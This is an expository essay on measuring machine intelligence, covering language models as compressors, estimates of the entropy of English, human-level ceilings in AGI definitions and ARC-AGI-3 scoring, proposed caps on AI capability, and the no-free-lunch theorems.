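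Delétang and colleagues tested large language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, reduced the text to 8.3% of its original size, while gzip reduced it to 32.3% even when it could process the whole file at once. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also beat the specialised formats PNG on images (48.0% against 58.5%) and FLAC on speech (21.0% against 30.3%). The paper's abstract reports even smaller percentages for Chinchilla on images and speech. As expected, Chinchilla did not compress random data.

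These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it makes the compressed version of a gigabyte of text about 140 times larger than the original. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, found a similar effect with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a megabyte of news published after the model. Qwen3-0.6B compressed the text to 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the ordinary compressor zstd, but the figure rose to 4,801 when he included the model. He estimates that it would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text before the total, including the model, was smaller than zstd's output.

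The sender can avoid sending the model if sender and receiver start with identical untrained models and both train on each piece of text as soon as it has been transmitted. The models stay identical, and the total message length is the sum of the losses during training plus the length of a short training program. This total counts everything the model had to learn from the text, which brings the measure closer to Chollet's concern with how a system acquires its skill.

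*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting the program's size in the score makes the contest irrelevant to modern AI. Under that rule, a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after compressing 800 terabytes of text. The essay proposes scoring models on text that nobody has written yet, such as next month's edits to Wikipedia, because a model can't have memorised it.

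In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 public language models needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They compared these results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. Models that compressed better scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and average score in each of the three areas.

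That is strong evidence that better compression and higher benchmark scores went together in models of that period. It doesn't show that compression causes the other abilities, since more training on more text could improve both. The straight line also has to end, because benchmark scores can't exceed 100% and bits per character can't fall below the floor.

Later work focuses more on what a model's compression keeps. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relationship found in ordinary language should carry over to code, which follows strict formal rules. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps only some of the information in its data. Benchmark performance depended on both how close to optimal this compression was and which information the model kept. Across 47 models, the amount of information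 about preferences correlated with performance at 0.76. *Information Capacity* (2025) instead divides a model's compression gains by a measure of the computation it uses, so the score is another measure of efficiency.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, though not necessarily to the structure we care about. A stenographer's shorthand and the astronomer Tycho Brahe's work both make a record shorter, but only Brahe's work helps anyone understand the heavens.

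### Looking for the floor of English

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so nobody can calculate its entropy. Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 by having people guess a text one letter at a time. Suppose we record only how many guesses each letter took. An exact copy of the guesser could rebuild the text from that list, so the list contains all the information in the text. Most letters take one guess, which makes the list highly compressible.

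Shannon put the uncertainty at about 1 bit per letter, compared with about 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. He thought the uncertainty stopped falling after about 100 letters of context. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives his estimate of the lower limit as 0.6 to 1.0 bits.

In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a curve on which uncertainty about the next letter keeps falling toward zero as the context grows. On his reading, uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the context's length, so a reader with 100 times as much context is one-tenth as uncertain. A text four times as long would contain only twice as much information in total.

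Language models have let researchers test much longer contexts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that the number of bits needed to encode each character of web text was still falling after 10,000 characters of context, though much more slowly than Hilberg's curve suggests. For poetry, the number seemed to level off. Lufkin and colleagues tested 500 books and 500 scientific documents with up to about 100 kilobytes of context and saw no plateau in either.

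In Lufkin and colleagues' data, each doubling of the context reduced prediction loss by roughly 77% to 83% as much as the doubling before it. If this continued forever, all the remaining doublings together would reduce the loss by only four to six times as much as the next one. Loss can therefore keep falling forever and have a floor above zero. Lufkin and colleagues worked with differences between losses partly because the floor is unknown.

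A second approach is to extrapolate to ever larger models. Since 2022, researchers have often fitted training results with a scaling law of the form

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the last two terms vanish and leave $E$, the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated value of 0.593 bits per byte for models that see 512 bytes of context. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638.

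Extrapolations like this are sensitive to small errors. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the one before, have losses of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. The second improvement is half the first, and if later ones keep halving, the floor is 0.60. If the third loss were 0.66 instead, the second improvement would be 40% of the first, and continuing at that ratio would put the floor at about 0.63, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement moves the estimated floor by about 0.03.

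| Source | Text | Bits per character or byte | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | printed English | 0.6 to 1.0 | estimated floor |
| Hilberg | Shannon's data | 0 | extrapolated floor |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | test text, 512 bytes of context | 0.593 | extrapolated floor |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | the same | 0.638 | cost for Kimi-K2-Base |
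| Greene | news from 2026 | 0.599 | cost for Qwen3-14B |

These figures disagree partly because they measure different things. The floor is higher for readers who see only 512 bytes than for readers who see a whole book. The kind of text matters too. Greene's largest model needed 0.60 bits per byte for news but 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which Joyce wrote in a language he largely invented. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) found that children's stories are easier to predict than other fiction, and poetry is harder.

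Even converting bits per token to bits per character adds some uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues measured about 3.7 bits per token on 925 stories from Reddit. They assume three to four characters per token, which gives between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon. At 4.8 characters per token, which Scheibner and colleagues found for another model on web text, the figure would be below 0.8.

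The number of bits per character a model needs to encode text is the text's entropy, which is the floor, plus a gap of unknown size. Measuring it can therefore show only that the floor is no higher than the model's result. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, which makes it hard to tell a lasting trend from an effect of limited data. The floor for English is very probably well below 1 bit per character, but the evidence doesn't establish how far below, or even rule out zero.

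### How the floor depends on computing power

Entropy is the lower limit on average prediction loss for a predictor with unlimited time. The limit can be much higher for a real predictor, and cryptography is an extreme example.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random. Suppose it turns a 128-bit key into a million bits, and a predictor has the program but not the key. A predictor with unlimited computing power can test all 2^128 keys. Each bit of the string rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after about 128 bits, usually only the correct key or a few candidates are left. The predictor can then predict the rest of the string, and the whole string can be compressed to little more than 128 bits.

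A limited predictor can't search all 2^128 keys. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years. If the generator is secure, the predictor can do no better than guess, and it needs about a million bits to encode the string. Extra computing power barely helps at first, since a predictor that can test 2^40 keys has only a 1 in 2^88 chance of finding the right one. The encoding stays near a million bits until the predictor can search a large share of the keys or someone finds a flaw in the generator.

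Finzi and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition. They consider only programs that can calculate their predictions within a time limit, and choose the one with the lowest total of two lengths:

- The length of the program itself is the data's epiplexity. It measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find.
- The average number of bits that the program then needs to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy. To that observer, these bits are noise.

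Truly random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost exactly like random bits to observers whose running time grows at most polynomially with the key's length. The output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, although its ordinary entropy is only the length of the key. The theorem describes what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't give an exact figure for a 128-bit key. It also assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

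More time cannot increase the total of the two lengths, and it may reduce the amount of structure an observer needs to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules decide which squares of a grid are alive at each step, and patterns emerge that move and collide. An observer with unlimited time can run the rules and predict the result exactly. An observer without enough time to do that predicts better by learning the patterns and how they interact, so it may need a longer program than the unlimited observer.

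This makes the irreducible loss of language models harder to interpret. Web pages contain passwords, hashes and encrypted text, and a real model needs many bits to encode some of these even when a short calculation produced them. A model that can't factor a 600-digit number may need about a thousand bits to encode its two prime factors, even though the number determines them. An extrapolated E may therefore be a floor for a certain kind of model with a certain amount of computation per token, and a different kind of model might reach a lower loss.

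### What the last few bits might contain

One objection to measuring intelligence by compression is that the hardest reasoning may save very few bits. Suppose a model compresses a million characters of text to 600,000 bits, and the text includes ten difficult problems, each followed by a four-digit answer. If the model can't solve them, it needs about 13.3 bits per answer, or 133 bits in all. Solving every problem would reduce the total by 0.02%. A model that solved none of them but saved 1,000 bits by predicting punctuation slightly better would get a better score.

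There is some indirect evidence for this objection. Scheibner and colleagues trained a model that soon came close to its final performance with short contexts, but its use of long contexts improved slowly, and the gains were small. So some of what models learn late changes the loss only slightly, though the study didn't test whether those gains involved reasoning. Huang and colleagues' study provides some evidence against the objection, because the models that compressed text better also scored higher in mathematics. But those models may have been too far from the floor to show what happens near it.

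We could count only the bits spent on the answers, but someone would then have to decide which parts of a text matter, and the measure would become much more like an ordinary test. Either way, the floor remains, but the objection means that two models very close to it could still differ greatly in what they can do.

### Prediction without action

Another objection is that a compression score doesn't measure how well a system acts. A perfect predictor of amateur chess games gives high probabilities to the mistakes amateurs make, and it doesn't need to work out the best move.

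The same problem arises with the safe. Ten questions about one code each usually leave 1,014 possible codes, or 9.99 bits of uncertainty. A predictor that receives those answers can do no better than give every remaining code an equal chance, but the agent that asked the questions chose them badly, since ten better ones would have identified the code. The compression score measures only how well a system handles the data it gets, not how well it chooses what to look at.

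Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, treat compression and search as separate abilities. Their program, AlexNot, attempts visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of Chollet's 2019 proposal. It prefers rules that compress a puzzle's examples well, but it must find them by evolutionary search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

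People who favour the compression view can reply that good predictions are most of what an agent needs, because an agent that can predict the consequences of every possible action only has to pick the best action. But in a game like chess, finding it takes an enormous search. AIXI carries out such a search, and an agent that made the same predictions but looked only one move ahead would score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure.

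## What ceiling appears when human ability is the yardstick?

A measure that uses human ability as its yardstick can stop at human level even if machines can do far better at the same task. Suppose the typical person needs 20 yes/no questions to find the safe's code. We score an agent by dividing 20 by the average number of questions it needs, and we cap the score at 1. An agent that needs 20 questions scores 1, and so does one that needs ten, the fewest possible. Without the cap, human ability would be only a unit of measurement, and the second agent would score 2, the highest score the puzzle allows.

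Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use human ability as a pass mark. A system can score above that mark unless it is also the highest possible score, in which case human ability becomes a ceiling.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and proficiency of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human test results. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10% of an AI's total score.

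| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

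Each ability has smaller parts. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, each worth 2% of the total score. Evaluators grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two evaluators can give the same system different totals. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival AGI definitions, still relied on the 2025 results.

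A score of 100% stands for one highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. This standard is higher than a college degree but much lower than the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, so no later model can score higher on that part. AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, but the system that solved it could still get only 10%. Similarly, reading speed is worth 1%, which GPT-4 already had, so a model that read a thousand times faster would get no more.

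Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Such an AI would presumably score 100%, the same as one that only just qualified as AGI.

"A Definition of AGI" accepts that other weights would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would rise from 57% to 74% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 41%. The ceiling would stay at 100%, because the weights always add up to 100%.

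"A Definition of AGI" warns that the total score can mislead. An AI could score 90% and still be unable to store new long-term memories, which would severely limit what it could do, so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile. The profile helps show where a system falls short of people, but not how far it exceeds them, because the score for each ability is capped at 10%.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) instead defines levels by percentiles of human performance, with the top level requiring a system to outperform all humans. This gives a system credit for surpassing the well-educated adult, but no further credit for improving once it outperforms everyone. Similarly, a racing car and a jet are both faster than every sprinter, so a scale based on sprinters' percentiles would rank them equally. Timing more sprinters would add detail to the scale only up to the fastest runner's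 speed.

### Learning a new game in fewer moves

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, compares AI systems with people on how efficiently they learn. It consists of 135 short video games on a grid of coloured cells. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and must work out how the game behaves and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

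The score depends on the number of actions. Thinking is free, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the AI's actions on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. *VISTA* (2026), a study that used the official scoring program, writes the rule as

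$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the total score is the average over all games. An unfinished level scores 0, so an AI that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game.

Doing better than the baseline therefore earns some credit, but very little. The level score reaches its cap once the AI uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, because the square root of 1.15 is about 1.07. The game score also stops at 100%. If the human baseline were 100 actions on every level, an AI that completed every level would get these scores:

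| Actions per level | Level score without a cap | Actual level score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 110 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 93 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 100% |
| 50 | 4 | 1.15 | 100% |
| 20 | 25 | 1.15 | 100% |

The extra 15% matters only when it makes up for a weaker level in the same game. An AI that reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% on the game.

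ARC Prize originally used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, and capped level scores at 1. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the rules changed. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. And because of the cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but 100% now represents typical human performance rather than nearly the best.

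Even so, "typical" means typical of those who completed the level. Every game had at least two human winners, which is why ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games. But in the published results for 25 of the games, people succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The human yardstick here combines the results of successful players, so a typical member of the public would probably score well below 100%.

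### How GPT-6 Astra reached the top

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

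With the second harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, averaging 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, reasoning that an AI might solve the games but only after far more exploration.

Another model could use half as many actions as Astra and score only 0.1 points higher. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside the official score, to distinguish runs that scored the same. Counting actions removes the human ceiling, but each level still has a shortest winning sequence. A player who doesn't yet know the rules could find that sequence only by luck, so the lowest average number of actions such a player can achieve is above that minimum.

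Astra's lead also depends on what the benchmark measures, and Astra would score far below people if the benchmark measured energy use. Its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. The organization doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and goals and cover a narrow range of skills. A system that matches people on the benchmark may still fall short of them elsewhere, and one that scores 100% may far exceed them.

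### Does the frame of reference have to be human?

Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that a measure of general intelligence needs a human frame of reference. Any such measure covers some set of tasks, and in his view the value of one set over another is entirely subjective. We would have no interest in a system that was good only at tasks unrelated to us, and might not even recognise it as intelligent.

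He also denied that human intelligence is universal. One of his examples is finding a route through a set of points on a page. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route by eye, but when they look for the longest one, they do worse than a very simple rule that keeps choosing the farthest point.

Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted a measure that could cover everything from very simple agents to ones far above humans, with no special place for people. Their score gives people no special place, but it still depends on the choice of programming language, which changes the weight given to each environment. Chollet could reply that someone always has to decide which environments matter, and that it is better to do so openly.

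I find no conflict between much of this and a scale that continues past human level.

Chollet's argument is about which tasks to include in a measure of intelligence, and it gives no reason to cap the score at human performance on those tasks. Curing diseases matters to people, and a system could be much better at it than any doctor. His formula also has no cut-off at human level.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to human intelligence as a model of generality. They argue that humans are specialists who seem general to themselves because they judge by the tasks they are good at. Their alternative to AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. Under this definition, human ability is a minimum rather than a ceiling. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important,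 so Chollet's point about scope applies here too.

A human yardstick has practical advantages. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition highly because it draws on a century of test construction and specifies exactly which people to compare AI with. The paper is more critical of how the definition treats autonomy, because it is unclear whether an AI that performs well only when prompted should qualify.

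### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at an October 2026 conference suggested limiting how intelligent future AI systems may become. The speakers offered few details, and Newton remarks that a lot depends on how one defines and assesses intelligence.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles behind the proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman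 and Brockman don't give a number for the first limit or say who would enforce it.

This would be a different kind of ceiling, one that people impose on machines that could otherwise exceed it. To enforce it, they would need a scale that still separates systems above human level. Suppose the rule allowed an AI to be up to twice as efficient as people at learning new games. In the table above, the system that needs 50 actions would be legal and the one that needs 20 would not, but both score 100%. The AGI score and the percentile scale have the same problem.

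OpenAI's suggested scale is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model needs an average of *b* bits per token, its perplexity is 2 to the power *b*. A model that needs 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the entropy of the text sets the minimum. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI's various abilities mostly draw on one process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

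Perplexity meets the basic requirement because it can distinguish two models even when both are above human level. But its scale has no human reference point, although Constantin quotes OpenAI calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". IQ, by contrast, is purely a comparison with other people.

Comparing models with people doesn't solve the problem. Greene's 0.60 bits per byte for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, is well below the 1 bit or so per letter that Shannon estimated from human guessers. The comparison is rough because the texts and methods differ, but it suggests that ordinary models already predict text better than people do, and few would call them superintelligent. Models would therefore already have passed a limit based on human prediction. OpenAI's first threshold would instead depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which requires a separate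 test.

A model's perplexity also leaves out much of what determines its abilities in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the proposal concerns the base model, before developers train it further. He considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. The rest of a system can also matter a lot. Changing only the harness raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

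The human abilities used for comparison can change too. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Altman says the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each new model could raise the limit for the next one.

Brock (2026) objects on a more basic level in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. A rule could avoid some of this difficulty by using only a ranking, for example by banning any model that outperforms an agreed reference system. But "twice as intelligent as a person" requires meaningful amounts, and perplexity doesn't provide them. A model that needs 3 bits per token has 1.5 times the loss of one that needs 2, but twice the perplexity, and neither ratio measures how much more intelligent the better model is.

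Regulators could avoid measuring intelligence by limiting things they can count. Newton mentions the computing power available to a system and the number of copies that may run at once. Computing power is an imperfect substitute because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount, so models could go on becoming more capable under a fixed limit. Mowshowitz quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

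## Can one ceiling hold in every environment?

The ceilings described so far depend on which environments count and how much weight each one has. The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, cover the case where every possible environment counts equally. All learners then have the same average score, so every learner reaches the ceiling.

### Four points and sixteen labellings

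Suppose each of four points, A, B, C and D, has a label of 0 or 1. There are 2^4 = 16 possible labellings. A learner sees that A is 0 and B is 1, and has to guess C. Four labellings fit what it has seen:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C is 0 in two of these labellings and 1 in the other two, so any guess about C is right in exactly two. If the learner also has to guess D, it gets both right in one labelling, exactly one right in two, and neither right in one, whatever it guesses.

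The learner could look for a pattern, copy B's label or always predict 0, and the count would be the same. The same count applies to the other three ways of labelling A and B, so every method is right about C in exactly eight of the 16 labellings.

The argument works for any number of points. Each labelling that fits the data can be paired with another that differs only at the point being guessed, so a guess that is right for one is wrong for the other.

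### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general version. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes it as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{loss} \mid d, \mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}(\text{loss} \mid d, \mathcal{B})$$

where $d$ is the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are any two learners, and the loss is a learner's expected error on cases outside the training data. The result has three main conditions:

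- All possible true rules count equally.
- Only cases outside the training data count. Otherwise, a learner that remembered the labels of A and B would beat one that forgot them.
- Each answer is simply right or wrong. Wolpert found that learners can differ if we square their errors instead. When C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an estimate of 1/2 always has a squared error of 1/4, while an estimate of 0 or 1 averages 1/2. The cautious learner does better, although it has learned nothing about C from A and B.

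One consequence is that cross-validation and "anti-cross-validation" do equally well on new cases, averaged over all possible rules. In cross-validation, researchers hold back part of their data, test several methods on it and choose the one that does best. In anti-cross-validation, they choose the one that does worst. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but says nobody has formally stated the assumption that makes cross-validation better.

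The theorem is consistent with the PAC guarantees, which hold for any true rule in a given class, because those guarantees are useful only when the class is limited. The class of all 16 labellings has a VC dimension of 4, so a learner can guarantee a low error rate for it only by seeing nearly all the points. PAC learning also counts errors on cases the learner has already seen.

### The theorem for search

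*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar result for search. In a search problem, each of a finite number of options has one of a finite number of values. An algorithm examines one option at a time and uses the values it has seen to choose the next. Averaged over every possible way of assigning the values, any two algorithms do equally well after the same number of steps. An algorithm that always moves toward higher values is therefore no better, on average, at finding high values than one that always moves toward lower ones.

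Repeat visits to an option don't count as steps, and performance can depend only on the values found, not on computing time.

The safe is an example if its owner will say only whether a particular code is correct. There are 1,024 possible problems, one for each code that could be correct. Trying the codes in any order, without repeats, takes an average of 512.5 attempts across these problems. They are only a few of the possible ways to assign values to codes, but Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem also holds for a set that contains every rearrangement of the same values, as this one does.

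The theorem doesn't apply to questions that halve the list of codes, because each answer gives information about many codes at once.

### What follows for a ceiling

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. A perfect record is possible in every history, but each method is right every day in exactly one history and wrong every day in exactly one other.

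A learner can average above 50% only if some worlds are weighted more heavily than others. If, in the four-point example, C has the same label as B in 90% of the worlds a learner might face, and A gives no further information, then copying B is right 90% of the time and no learner can do better. If C instead differs from B in 90% of the worlds, the ceiling is still 90%, but the learner that copies B is right only 10% of the time.

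Wolpert and Macready describe this as a matter of alignment. An algorithm's average performance is its performance on each problem, weighted by that problem's probability, so it does well on average if it is good at the likely problems.

Knowing that some worlds are more likely than others doesn't help a learner unless it also knows which ones. If C is equally likely to come from the worlds that usually match B or from the worlds that usually don't, every learner again has a 50% chance of getting its first guess right. Wolpert and Macready prove a general version of this by averaging over all possible sets of probabilities. They conclude that structure in the problems justifies choosing a particular algorithm only if the person choosing knows what the structure is.

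### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

In his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, Chollet used the theorem to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He saw human intelligence as specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, accepts the theorem but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the real world is far from evenly random. If all sequences of coin tosses were equally likely, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would still have an even chance of landing tails next, but anyone would expect a real coin with that record to land heads again.

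He argues that one predictor can be more general than another relative to the environments the real world tends to produce. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability from past tosses, works for a coin of any bias. A person can also spot repeating patterns, such as heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn any sequence that a short program can generate.

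We can check this by calculating how many bits three simple rules need, on average, to encode 1,000 tosses:

| Rule | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 | 1,410 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 | 924 |

Laplace's rule is close to the best possible for all three coins. In the last column it estimates only the share of heads, which is a third, while a person who noticed the pattern would need very few bits after the first few repeats.

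The drawback is that Laplace's rule loses about four bits on a fair coin. Sequences with 450 to 550 heads make up more than 99% of all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, but Laplace's rule gives them only about 10% of the probability. It gives the other 90% to the rare lopsided sequences. So it does slightly worse on almost every sequence and far better on a few, including those that biased coins produce. Wolpert and Macready point out that search algorithms with equal average performance can differ similarly, with one winning by a lot on a few problems and losing by a little on many.

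Yudkowsky remarks that none of the predictors he discusses has to do much worse in a fully random world. This is true of Laplace's rule, but the fixed 73% rule needs 172 extra bits to encode a fair coin's flips.

The theorem also can't show that machines will stay near human level. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than chance either, yet they can do many things that an octopus can't. Yudkowsky's example is walking on the Moon, where people had never lived but the laws of physics were the same.

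Chollet also asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its eight limbs. That is an empirical question, and the theorem doesn't help answer it. Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly planes.

Chollet is right that no mind can be good at all possible problems. But a mind that works only in worlds with regularities could still be good at nearly everything that matters to anyone living in one, and the theorem doesn't limit how good it could be at those things.

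### What the theorems leave standing

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving all possible worlds equal weight because the best guess about a new case then remains fifty-fifty, no matter how many examples a learner has seen. Using equal weights therefore means assuming that learning is impossible, so all learners tie.

Wolpert has said that he doesn't claim equal weights describe the real world. He uses them to compare algorithms, and argues that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to give a reason to expect the problems that suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on the equal weights, so he has to justify them. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign an objective probability to every possible learning situation.

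They defend the weaker claim that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. This claim is about individual situations rather than an average over them. In one textbook version, a learner sees at most half of the possible cases. Averaged over all rules, it gets half of the unseen cases wrong, so its expected error rate must be at least 1/4 for at least one rule. Another learner that always outputs that rule makes no errors.

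This rules out a learner that is the best everywhere, but it doesn't make all learners equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless binary sequences, which show that for any computable predictor, another succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too. So predictors can keep getting better without any being the best.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main point is that many standard learning methods need a model as well as data. The model is a set of assumptions the user makes about the problem. A Bayesian learner, for example, can't produce an answer without a prior. Such a method can be proved to be the best relative to its model, which is the kind of ceiling a Bayes-optimal learner reaches, so each model has its own ceiling. On this view, every inference needs some assumption, but no single assumption is common to all inferences,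 so nobody has to prove that the whole universe is suited to learning.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) ask what real problems have in common. Almost all possible data sets have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string. If labels are random, using a classifier to encode them can save only about as many bits as the classifier's own shortest description contains. A 1,000-bit classifier can therefore shorten the encoding of a million random yes/no labels by only about 0.1%.

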